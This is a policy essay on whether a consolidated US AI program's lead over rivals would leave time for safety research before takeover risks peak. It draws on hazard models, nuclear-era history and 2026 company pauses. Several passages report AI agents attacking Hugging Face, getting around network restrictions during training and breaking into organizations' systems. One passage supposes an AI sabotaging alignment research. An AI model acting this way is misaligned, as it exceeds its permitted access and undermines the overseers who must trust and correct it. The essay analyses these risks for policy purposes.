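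Security measures that slow theft also make cyber sabotage harder. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to sabotage, rivals could deter them only by threatening missile strikes. A well-protected program with a long lead might therefore face fewer but more dangerous attacks.

The government could try to reassure its rivals, deter them, or prepare for the damage. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) puts surviving hostile uses of AI ahead of winning the race or restricting its pace. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends committing in advance to specific responses to theft or sabotage, such as economic sanctions, and calls the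 lack of such a policy a significant gap in American strategy.

### How to tell which effects prevail

Some of the evidence could be available before a merger. Two laboratories could pool their compute for one research project and compare its progress with similar projects that each ran alone. That would test the square-root assumption and give an early indication of how much coordination slows research. Intelligence agencies could also track how much of China's compute its largest project controls. A rise in that project's share of the world's compute from 1 percent toward 10 percent would suggest that a Chinese merger was under way, whether or not American laboratories merged.

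After a merger, the capability gap would be the best early measure of whether pooling was working. In the example, it grows by 30 percent in the first three months, while the calendar lead is still falling. If the gap did not grow, the program could check whether outsiders had sped up or its own progress had slowed. A slowdown in its own progress would point to bureaucracy or lost innovation.

Finding out why outsiders had sped up would be harder. Theft or leaks would be the likely cause if they reproduced the program's unpublished methods soon after it developed them, but if they advanced by different methods, they were probably doing more research of their own. Stolen weights might leave no visible sign, particularly if a state used them in secret, so a growing measured gap would not prove that the program had prevented theft.

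## How much time would the lead have to provide?

In Gan's example, a program six months ahead could stop for twelve months before an outsider that mostly copies caught up. Whether twelve months is enough depends on how much work the program has to finish, and estimates of the time needed run from about one year to more than 25. All of these estimates are judgments, because nobody has yet made a superhuman AI system safe.

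### A year or two

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives the best-known low estimate in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He believes "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Developers would have to spend the time on alignment, which means making AI systems reliably do what their developers intend.

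Amodei thinks extra time would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack. He compares studying those models' alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can do both, so researchers can examine real failures. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists better-run laboratories, alignment, longer testing and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) as what he wants the time for. He doesn't explain why this would take one or two years rather than five.

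He is asking for a delay in reaching dangerous capabilities, which doesn't require a complete stop. A program can reach them a year later by stopping for a year or by working at half speed for two years. In Gan's constant-speed example, the outsider catches up at the end of the one-year stop. After two years at half speed, the program would still be ahead and could stop for another seven months. But at half speed, the program's systems keep getting stronger while researchers try to understand them.

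Amodei doesn't want the United States to give up its lead to gain this time. According to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), he thinks the perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down, and that the more ambitious forms of global agreement are unlikely. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he also writes in that essay that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

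The lead he describes may therefore not provide as much time as he wants. One option is to widen the lead first. Anthropic argues that tighter chip controls and action against distillation could give democracies a "commanding lead" by 2028. Another option is to slow down in ways that give up little of the lead, but those may also gain little time.

Anthropic's recent measures show how little. It has put off training its next model by six weeks, and it now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop later ones. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates the effects in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026):

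| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, throughout the takeoff period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

He expects the six-week training delay to hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. These are medians from very uncertain forecasts. If they are roughly right, a program can't count every month of postponed training as a month gained for safety.

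### Ten years or more

Lifland objects that Amodei's plan allows too little time. He thinks making the risk very small would take "many years of slowdown", far longer than the American lead over China, so the United States would probably need an international agreement. He doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI.

The AI Futures Project set out such an agreement in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario it published in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. As Gan describes the plan, the two countries agree in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Each country declares its computing hardware, and inspectors count chips and check data centers. The pause alone lasts five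 years, compared with a catch-up time of one year in Gan's example.

Others want more time. The scenario includes an alternative, Plan S, which one participant in the AI Futures Project's online discussion described as an attempt to gain more than 25 years. Another participant thought that heavily restricting the supply of compute might by itself gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. A participant who hoped to use the time to enhance human intelligence suggested that humanity could be further from solving alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the moon. On that view, no lead over outside developers would be long enough.

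Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, grouped plans for reducing the risk of AI takeover by how much time developers would have. With a strong international agreement, they might have about ten years. If the US government made lead time a national-security priority, which is the case most like a consolidated program, they might have one to three years. A leading company that spent its own lead on safety might have two to nine months. Holden Karnofsky, who has written widely on AI risk, described a scenario in which a single leading developer might be ahead by anything from some months to two years. Neither writer measured these times, but the differences affect planning because a company with a few months has to rely on existing methods, while a ten-year agreement leaves time to look for new ones.

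### What would a year of safety research achieve?

Estimates of the time needed range from one year to many, largely because people disagree about how quickly safety research reduces danger. The AI Futures Project, in its proposals for slowing American development, gives an example in which takeoff would last 18 months at full speed, with a 75 percent chance that AI takes over irreversibly. If independent assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it, that chance might fall to about 40 percent while the United States stayed ahead of China. This would mean a risk of roughly 1 percent a month with three frontier companies.

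The AI Futures Project chose these numbers for illustration and says it is very uncertain about them. It also calls the remaining risk enormous in one sense. US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, and an air crash would be far less serious than the failure considered here.

Gan derives a rate of safety research from the example by assuming that a 12-month pause causes the drop in risk from 75 to 40 percent. The benefit of a one-year pause in his model is therefore an assumption taken from the AI Futures Project. His results show what follows if that assumption is right, but they can't confirm that a year would be enough.

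In the simplest case, a developer with no rivals pauses for L months at the start of the takeoff period, then continues at full speed. Its cumulative hazard is:

H = (h/σ)(1 − e^(−σL)) + 1.39e^(−σL)

The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where H has two terms. The first is the danger of using existing systems during the pause, which starts at h = 0.0024 a month. The second is the danger of the later full-speed development, which is 1.39 without a pause and shrinks as safety knowledge grows. The rate of safety learning, σ, is 0.086 a month when safety research gets its usual 5 percent of compute. Capability research normally gets half of the developer's compute, and if the developer moves that half to safety as well, σ rises to about 0.186.

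The table shows the pause needed for different levels of risk, calculated from Gan's formulas. Only the 12-month figure appears in the paper.

| Remaining probability of catastrophe | Pause with usual safety research | Pause with capability compute moved to safety |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 12 months | 5.5 months |
| 20% | 22.5 months | 10 months |
| 10% | 33 months | 14.5 months |
| 5% | 47 months | 19 months |

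The time needed depends largely on how much risk the government will accept and how hard the program works during the pause. If the government accepts a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, the program might fit the work into a year. Reducing the risk to 5 percent would take 19 months, even with eleven times the usual share of compute for safety. The program could not meet a standard like aviation's, because using the existing systems would already carry more risk than that standard allows.

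These figures assume that a year of ordinary safety research cuts later danger by about 64 percent. If it cuts the danger by only 10 percent, lowering the probability of catastrophe to 20 percent would take about 11 years, even with the extra compute. Nobody has measured the true rate, and it may not be steady. Researchers could make no progress for years and then solve the problem, or solve the easy parts quickly and get stuck on the rest.

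### What does a pause buy if outsiders carry on?

An outside developer limits how long the program can pause and can also cause a catastrophe itself. In Gan's main case, the probability of catastrophe is 80 percent if the leader and follower both race. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months and moves its research compute into safety, the probability falls to 29 percent, with 19 percentage points from the leader's systems and 10 from the follower's. The pause uses up the leader's entire lead.

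Most of the benefit comes from the work done during the pause. If the leader pauses for the same 12 months but uses all its compute to serve customers, the probability of catastrophe is 71 percent. A consolidated program that paused without a research plan, or spent the time reorganizing its staff, could use up its whole lead and gain very little.

A pause by both countries can last longer because neither is catching up. In Gan's model, the probability of catastrophe is 27 percent with a 12-month mutual pause, barely lower than with a pause by the leader alone. It falls to 7 percent with a 24-month mutual pause and 2.3 percent with a 36-month one. The main advantage of an agreement in this model is therefore that the pause can continue into a second and third year.

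A slower takeoff leaves more time for accidents. If takeoff at full speed lasts 36 months instead of 18, the leader can still pause alone for only about 12 months, and the best such pause leaves a 49 percent probability of catastrophe instead of 29 percent.

All these results depend on what Gan assumes happens when the first country finishes. In the main case, Gan assumes that the danger from both countries ends once one of them has AI that surpasses top human experts in every field. That country might, for example, use its AI to stop the other from building anything dangerous. Gan also calculates the results if the danger continues until each country has finished its own takeoff period.

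| What the countries do | Danger ends when the first country finishes | Danger continues until both finish |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader pauses alone for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Leader slows down, with 5% of compute for capability research and 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

If the danger continues, the leader's one-year pause reduces the probability of catastrophe by only five percentage points. The pause makes the leader's systems much safer, but the follower still has to go through the same dangerous stages. In the model, the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader does at full speed. Even a two-year pause by both countries mostly postpones the follower's danger.

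A longer lead can't solve this problem by itself, because a program five years ahead could perfect its own systems and an outsider could still lose control of a less advanced one. For the lead to protect anyone from outsiders, the program has to help or restrain them before their systems become dangerous.

The program could share what it learns about safety. Gan finds that the 94 percent in the table would fall to 62 percent if the follower's safety research matched the leader's normal pace, and to 47 percent if the follower kept its slower pace but also adopted half of the leader's safety progress. Publishing safety methods could therefore do more good than many extra months of pause. But the program would have to publish them in time, and a developer in a hurry might not use them. In Stafford and colleagues' model, safer technology can also tempt a hostile follower to rush.

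The program could instead stop outsiders from continuing. The government could use the law to stop American startups, but stopping a foreign state could mean persuasion, sabotage or force. The program might also need to stop every serious outsider, including groups working from published weights. Governments that expected this would have the reason for early sabotage that Hendrycks and Khoja describe. A lead would be most valuable if it let the program stop outsiders, but rivals could then also try hardest to take it away.

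The two columns are extremes. A program that finished first might be able to protect against some outside systems but not others, for example by repairing software flaws before a weaker AI could exploit them. The value of a lead would then lie between the two results.

### A budget for the lead

A program that pauses can't spend its whole catch-up time on safety research. It might discover late that an outsider is advancing faster than expected, and resuming work takes time. It might also have misjudged the gap to begin with. Its catch-up time has to cover all of these:

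catch-up time ≥ safety work + time to notice and restart + error in measuring the gap

Suppose the safety work needs 12 months, noticing and restarting take one month, and the program allows two months for error. The program would then need 15 months of catch-up time, three more than Gan's example provides. With only 12 months, it could plan on nine months of safety work. Under the earlier formula for a developer without rivals, cutting the pause from 12 months to nine raises the probability of catastrophe from about 15 percent to about 24 percent.

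One month to notice and restart is optimistic. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI's engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorized network traffic in May 2026 but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. If a company can take two months to understand what is happening on its own network, a foreign project that is trying to hide could take much longer to detect. Restarting could also be slow if the program had moved its staff and hardware to other work.

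Two months is also a small margin for error. When diffusion supplies 80 percent of an outsider's progress, catch-up time is about twice the calendar lead, so each month of error in the lead changes catch-up time by about two months. If the program believes it is six months ahead but is only five, it loses two months of catch-up time. If it is only four months ahead, the bottom of the AI Futures Project's range, it loses four. Misjudging how much outsiders copy can lose just as much time. With a six-month lead and a diffusion share of 50 percent instead of 80, catch-up time is about eight months, which would leave five for safety work.

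The program could close the three-month shortfall in the example by slowing diffusion. Slowing it by a fifth on the day the pause began would raise catch-up time only to about 13.4 months, and reaching 15 months would take a cut of about 38 percent. A cut of a fifth made a year earlier would be nearly enough, because the gap would have widened by the time the pause began.

The next table uses Gan's constant-speed formulas to show how far diffusion would have to fall to allow different amounts of safety work, with three months still set aside for delays and error.

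| Safety work | Catch-up time needed | Cut in diffusion if it starts with the pause | Cut if it starts years before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 12 months | None | None |
| 12 months | 15 months | 38% | 20% |
| 18 months | 21 months | 77% | 43% |
| 24 months | 27 months | 95% | 56% |

The figures in the third column are too optimistic for the longer pauses. In Gan's fuller model, where the outsider's compute keeps growing, ending diffusion completely on the first day would give only about 20 months. To stop completely for two years, the upper end of Amodei's "year or two", a program would need to start protecting its secrets long before it stopped.

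Slowing the outsider's own research would also help. If the program slowed diffusion by a fifth and chip controls slowed the outsider's research by a fifth, the outsider would advance at four-fifths of its former speed, and its catch-up time would immediately rise from 12 months to 15.

The program would need a longer lead if a hostile outsider might start to gamble before catching up. Extra time doesn't account for theft in the same way, since theft could remove the entire lead at once.

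### Could AI do the safety work in time?

If alignment takes many years, no realistic lead over outside developers would be long enough. The main reply is that AI systems could do much of the work, so a year with highly capable systems might achieve more than a decade without them. This is part of why the AI Futures Project would rather slow down late in the takeoff period.

If the work would take ten years at today's pace and the program has nine months, AI has to make it about 13 times as fast. Nearly all the work must speed up, which is harder to achieve. If people have to do even a tenth of it at their own pace, for example by checking results or deciding what counts as safe, that part alone takes a year. If they have to do a twentieth, that part takes six months, and AI must do the other nine and a half years' work in the remaining three months.

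Lifland has considered this reply, but he calls the companies' plans for using AI to accelerate safety research "nebulous" and still expects the work to take longer than a year or two. An AI system capable of doing most alignment research might also be capable of sabotaging it, or of aligning its successor to itself instead of to people. The program would therefore need a way to check the work before relying on it, and people would be slower to hand this checking over to AI than any other part of the work.

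Waiting for more capable AI also means using the lead later. In Gan's main case, the best time for the leader to begin a one-year pause is the start of the takeoff period, but he assumes a month of safety research is equally productive at every stage. If AI made later months far more productive, a later pause could be better. But by then the program's systems would be more dangerous, and so would any that an outsider copied or stole.

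Slowing down late also lets a follower narrow the gap when both sides have highly capable systems, which can raise the total risk in Gan's model. With no foreign rival, a cap on monthly risk lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent, and a rule that developers may use only older models for AI research lowers it to 68 percent. With a follower racing, the cap raises the probability from 80 to 97 percent, and the older-models rule raises it to 87 percent. More productive safety research could reverse these results, but the paper doesn't test by how much.

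Outsiders could also use AI to speed up their own research. If AI made both the program's safety work and an outsider's capability research ten times as fast, the program would get no more safety work done before the outsider caught up. The reply is therefore strongest if the program's AI is much better than anyone else's and the program can keep that advantage during the pause.

A lead too short for the safety work could still be long enough for negotiation. Lifland would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and try to reach an agreement during the pause. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China. If China needed twelve months to catch up, the United States would have to complete the talks in that time and rely on the agreement to provide the years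 needed for safety work.

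## Would a program that is far ahead slow down?

A long lead would give a consolidated program time for safety work, but its leaders might use that time to get further ahead. In the formal models, a lead weakens the incentive to rush. Whether a government would actually slow down depends on its politics and on how the program is run. The closest evidence comes from the nuclear programs of the 1940s and 1950s and from what AI companies did in 2026.

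### The atomic bomb after Germany gave up

The Manhattan Project began as a race against Germany. In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton warned that the Germans might drop atomic bombs on the United States the following year. He had no intelligence about their work and assumed that they knew as much as the Americans did. That same month the German leadership decided against a full-scale program, because it expected a bomb to come too late to affect the war.

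The Americans took more than two years to be sure of this. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German program was making no significant progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he could not accept this as final while some evidence still suggested otherwise. In February Secretary of War Henry Stimson told members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race with the enemy, but by June he was describing that race in the past tense. In November an Allied scientific mission that had examined captured documents and laboratories concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to have one soon. Groves seems to have remained unconvinced until the Allies seized Germany's nuclear materials and scientists in the spring of 1945.

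The project did not slow down, although by then nobody else was close to building a bomb. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan in August. According to CERN Courier, few people at the Los Alamos laboratory questioned whether to continue, even though they knew Japan lacked the resources to build a bomb.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the laboratory's British team, was the only scientist to leave once Germany was no longer competing to build a bomb. *Rotblat Account*, an excerpt from his memoir, describes a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves said that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Rotblat sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

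The most common reason Rotblat's colleagues gave him for staying was curiosity about whether their calculations would prove correct. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly, while others agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that these groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work. He wrote this forty years later and admitted that he might not have remembered Groves's exact words.

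The money already spent gave officials another reason to finish. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who directed war mobilization, warned President Roosevelt that the project had cost almost $2 billion and would face "relentless investigation and criticism" if it failed.

This history suggests that a program can outlast the rival it was created to beat. Japan became the target and the Soviet Union the future opponent, and the managers still had a large budget to justify. The history is weaker evidence about whether a program would pause for safety. Stopping in 1944 would have meant giving up a weapon in the middle of a war, and a few more months of research would not have made the bomb safer for the world. Many scientists worried about a postwar arms race, but a delay might not have prevented one. AI developers could lose control of what they build, which gives them a reason for caution that the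 bomb's builders did not have.

### A lead that was shorter than it looked

Only the United States had atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and its weapons program slowed down in some ways. Many scientists left Los Alamos, the hydrogen bomb had a low priority, and by the end of 1947 the country had only 13 atomic bombs. The main reason was demobilization after the war, but officials also felt little urgency because they expected the monopoly to last.

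They disagreed widely about how long another country would need to catch up. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw wartime science, wrote in 1944 that a capable country could do it in three or four years, whereas Groves spoke of as many as twenty. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1953 as the most likely one. With considerable help from espionage, the Soviet Union tested a bomb on August 29, 1949, almost four years before the agency's most likely date.

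The surprise set off a debate over whether to build the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. In October a committee of scientists chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer advised against a crash program. Most of its members argued that if the Soviet Union ever used a hydrogen bomb, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its atomic bombs. President Truman decided to go ahead on January 31, 1950. According to accounts of the final meeting, he asked whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb, and when his advisers said yes, he decided within minutes.

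The United States was still far ahead in 1950, with well over a hundred bombs, but it sped up because its lead had shrunk sooner than expected. The contrast with the previous four years fits the theory that those in the lead hurry less when they feel secure. It also shows how overestimating a lead can do harm, because a government that believes it has years may not plan for the end of its lead and then react in a rush when it comes.

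Governments can also fail to notice that they are ahead. In the late 1950s American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years, and the United States hurried to build its own. In 1961 a new estimate put the Soviet total at four, compared with about forty American missiles. The buildup continued even after the United States learned of this lead, and by 1967 it had deployed 1,000 of its new Minuteman missiles.

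### How long have past leads lasted?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares past technology races to judge how long the leader in AI might stay ahead. The table shows the gap between the first and second countries for some of the technologies he considers. Each gap is the time between the two countries' first successful tests or flights, except in the last row, which uses deployment dates.

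| Technology | First country | Second country | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 | 9 months |
| Intercontinental missile | Soviet Union, August 1957 | United States, November 1958 | 15 months |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
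| Person in space | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | 3 weeks |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | About 5 years |

Some of these gaps depend on what counts as catching up. The Soviet device of 1953 got only part of its energy from fusion. The Soviet Union first tested a two-stage bomb like the American one in November 1955, and the gap would be three years if measured to that test.

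Most of the gaps are shorter than the two years that some advocates of a slowdown want for safety work. Bostrom argues that how much a gap matters depends on how fast AI advances in the final stage. If that stage takes only weeks, a leader a few months ahead could finish it before anyone else began, but if it takes years, several projects could be in it at once.

The comparison leaves out races with no second finisher, such as landing people on the Moon, so it probably makes leads look shorter than they often are. It also doesn't show whether the leaders used the extra time to be careful.

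There are other reasons not to apply the nuclear cases directly to AI. Levin (2020) accepts critics' point that AI research has an open culture, whereas wartime nuclear work was coordinated and covert. AI laboratories have since become more secretive, but outsiders can still hire their staff and query their products. Secret progress may also be harder to detect in AI. American aircraft picked up fallout from the first Soviet bomb within days, but training a model leaves no such trace in the air. Finally, AI research lacks the clear goal of a bomb project, so a program's leaders could always argue for pausing after the next model instead of this one.

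### What AI companies promised and did in 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, includes a promise to delay that applies only when the company is ahead. Anthropic must have built, or be about to build, a "highly capable" model, meaning roughly one that could automate or greatly speed up the work of large research teams. It must also have clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic promises that it will then delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise holds only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead."

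The policy doesn't define a significant lead in months or any other unit. It also promises that, even without a lead, Anthropic will hold back if every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, until Anthropic's own case matches theirs.

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had earlier made a broader promise to pause whenever it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place, although an escape clause let it relax its standards if a competitor was advancing without similar ones. Anthropic now argues that if a careful developer stops alone, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. Williams and Freund largely agree. They were concerned about the loss of the commitment, but they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

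Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it was still free to pause in any circumstances. So although its commitment to delay under the first condition depends on whether it has a lead, it can choose to delay without one.

Within months, both Anthropic and OpenAI had paused some of their work while rivals were close behind or ahead:

- In August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks. It had found in July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28.
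- On September 20 an OpenAI agent got around network restrictions during training. The company then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models.
- Anthropic reported at the end of August that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Its models had broken into three organizations' systems during badly configured tests.
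- In November Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks.

According to Epoch AI, the typical lead at the frontier had lasted only about seven weeks. Neither company could have assumed that it would still be ahead after a long pause, so these decisions are evidence against the view that only a clear leader can risk stopping. But the pauses were short or partial, and Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only a few days.

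Most of the pauses followed security failures at the companies that paused, so a visible accident may do more to slow a developer than a comfortable lead does. Public embarrassment and a Senate inquiry into the Hugging Face attack probably added to the pressure on OpenAI. A secret government program could have similar accidents without the public learning of them, and it would then stop only if its own managers were alarmed enough.

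In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. Writing in June, he saw only financial and physical limits on either race. The companies' later pauses are a partial exception, but neither government has paused AI development in the same way.

### Reasons to hurry that come from inside the program

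A government that creates an AI program to beat China may find it hard to pause once it is ahead. Forethought makes this point about its own argument for a larger lead, noting that a merger could give the United States more time to pause but also make a pause politically harder. Officials who had asked Congress for money to win a race would have to explain why the program had paused.

Some proposals aim for both caution and speed. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* argues that a healthy lead would give democracies a margin of error around the arrival of superintelligence, but also says that the United States "must win". *America's Superintelligence Project* calls for oversight comparable to the nuclear chain of command and describes an "imperative for speed". A program with both aims would need to decide in advance which takes priority.

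In September 2026 President Donald Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to the Associated Press. Three days later he and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and not legally enforceable. Neither the remark nor the accord suggests that a program run by this administration would choose a long pause, although it might after a serious accident. A later president might also take a different view.

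The essay *'Winning' AI Arms Races* challenges advocates of a race to explain what they would do after winning. If the United States reached AGI a year or two before China, it could try to sabotage Chinese projects, seek an international ban, share the technology, or enjoy the economic growth until China caught up. The essay argues that without an explicit plan, governments will probably choose whatever is easiest. The same problem applies to safety research, which will have to compete with other uses of the program's staff and hardware unless someone has decided beforehand to use the lead for it.

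Officials can also win larger budgets by describing rivals as close. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how companies have used competition with China to argue for contracts, spending and lighter regulation. The Defense Department's request for AI funding rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while contractors such as Palantir and Scale AI called for more spending to counter China. The timing doesn't prove that their warnings caused the increase. Altman told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and one official concluded that he was using the claim as a sales pitch.

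A government program's managers would have a similar incentive, since admitting to a wide lead could make next year's budget harder to defend. Transformer also argues that the race to AGI is largely a misconception, because China's main AI strategy doesn't mention AGI and Beijing has not concentrated the country's compute. Its writer co-wrote a paper making the same case, so this is partly advocacy. And Chinese labs can be close competitors even if their government isn't racing toward AGI.

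The armed forces would also put pressure on the program. A program that was far ahead could offer them capabilities no enemy had, and commanders who had received one useful system would want its successor. During a war or a crisis, they could argue that delay was costing lives, as some of Rotblat's colleagues did about the war with Japan. The military could still use existing models during a pause in training, but the program might have to divert safety researchers to adapt them.

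Teams inside the program might also race each other for hardware, promotion or the president's attention. Governments sometimes encourage this. In 1952 the United States opened a second nuclear weapons laboratory, at Livermore in California, after critics complained that Los Alamos was moving too slowly on the hydrogen bomb. The two laboratories competed for decades to design weapons. Keeping the former companies as separate divisions of an AI program would make such rivalry more likely, but it would also keep some of the independent scrutiny that merging them could remove.

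### Why a program might slow down anyway

A program would still have some advantages over separate companies in slowing down. Three companies that want to slow down together have to trust one another or persuade a government to enforce an agreement. In a consolidated program, one official could order every team to stop, and managers could check that the teams had complied. The government could also restrict American startups' access to compute, which no company could do to a competitor.

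A program might not need to compete for customers either. In Gan's model of three evenly matched laboratories, competition for a commercial prize accounts for most of the pressure to hurry. A program that sold nothing would lose that motive, but total pressure could fall much less if officials valued military or diplomatic superiority as highly as a company values its market.

Having one person in charge could make responsibility clearer. If three companies race and one causes a disaster, each can say that the others forced it to hurry. A president who had ordered a single program to continue would have no such excuse. But the public can hold a president responsible only if it knows about the decision, and secrecy can hide disagreement as well as accidents. After Rotblat asked to leave Los Alamos, the chief of intelligence there produced a dossier that falsely accused him of being a spy.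 The chief conceded that the dossier was worthless but still insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving.

A US president has ended a program that a rival believed was ahead, but the rival didn't end its own. In November 1969 Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and shut down the American effort to develop them. The United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so he gave up less than a president would by halting AI that seemed militarily decisive. The Soviet Union assumed that the Americans would cheat, and partly for that reason it built the largest biological weapons program in history.

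Winning a race can also reduce support for the program that won it. NASA's budget peaked in 1966, three years before the first Moon landing, and the agency later canceled its last three planned landings. But the Moon race had a clear finish line, whereas AI development would continue to offer economic and military gains after the program reached AGI. A government might lose interest in racing if China fell far behind, but those gains would still give it a reason to continue developing AI.

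These advantages help a program carry out a decision to stop more than they help it reach one. A government could pause more completely than several companies could, but it could also override everyone who disagreed if it wanted to hurry.

### Rules for using the lead

A program could commit in advance to using part of its lead for safety. The commitment would have to specify what counts as a lead, who measures it, how much evidence is enough, and who can change the terms.

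How the lead is measured makes a large difference. In Gan's constant-speed example, the program starts 12 points and six months ahead, and an outsider that mostly copies needs 12 months to catch up. The table shows how long a pause would last under three possible rules, calculated from Gan's formulas.

| When the program must resume work | Length of pause |
|---|---|
| When its calendar lead falls below six months | No restart before the outsider catches up |
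| When the capability gap has halved | About 4 months |
| When three months of catch-up time remain | 9 months |

The first rule fails because the calendar lead rises during a pause even as the outsider gets closer. The second would end the pause with about eight months of catch-up time left. The third uses the most of the lead, but it requires an estimate of how much outsiders copy, which nobody has measured reliably.

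The people who run the program should not be the only ones measuring its lead. Groves had his own intelligence group to investigate Germany's work, so the man in charge of building the bomb also helped judge whether the original reason for building it still applied. The managers of an AI program could exaggerate a rival's progress if a wide lead would require them to stop. A separate agency with access to the program's test results and to foreign intelligence would have less reason to exaggerate.

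The standard of proof could matter even more. Anthropic's promise to delay when it is ahead applies only if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. Groves demanded similar certainty about Germany and didn't get it until more than a year after the British had reached the right conclusion. A program that needed proof before it slowed down might never have enough. The opposite rule would require the program to pause at a dangerous level of capability unless it had good evidence of a close rival. That would make a pause more likely, but it would also increase the risk that a hidden competitor would overtake the program.

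A rule can also discourage honest testing. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic's old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher capability threshold, because doing so would bring costly safeguards or even a pause. A government program would have the same incentive if its own staff decided when a model was dangerous enough to stop work. Independent evaluators could decide instead, provided the program could not withhold its strongest models from them.

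Any commitment can be reversed. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, writes in *responsible scaling policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy, though he accepts that Anthropic had given the impression of binding itself. The original promise lasted less than two and a half years. Forethought expects checks on a single project to be easier to abandon than the limits imposed by competitors, because the checks would be a matter of policy rather than survival.

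Congress could make the pause harder to reverse by writing the rule into law and requiring a public vote before the program resumed work. It could also withhold money for new training runs while continuing to fund safety research, so that a president who wanted to restart early would need Congress's approval. Congress could still repeal the law if it thought China was catching up. To reduce the pressure to do so, it could set the conditions for ending the pause before the pause began and have the independent agency report regularly on whether the program had met them.
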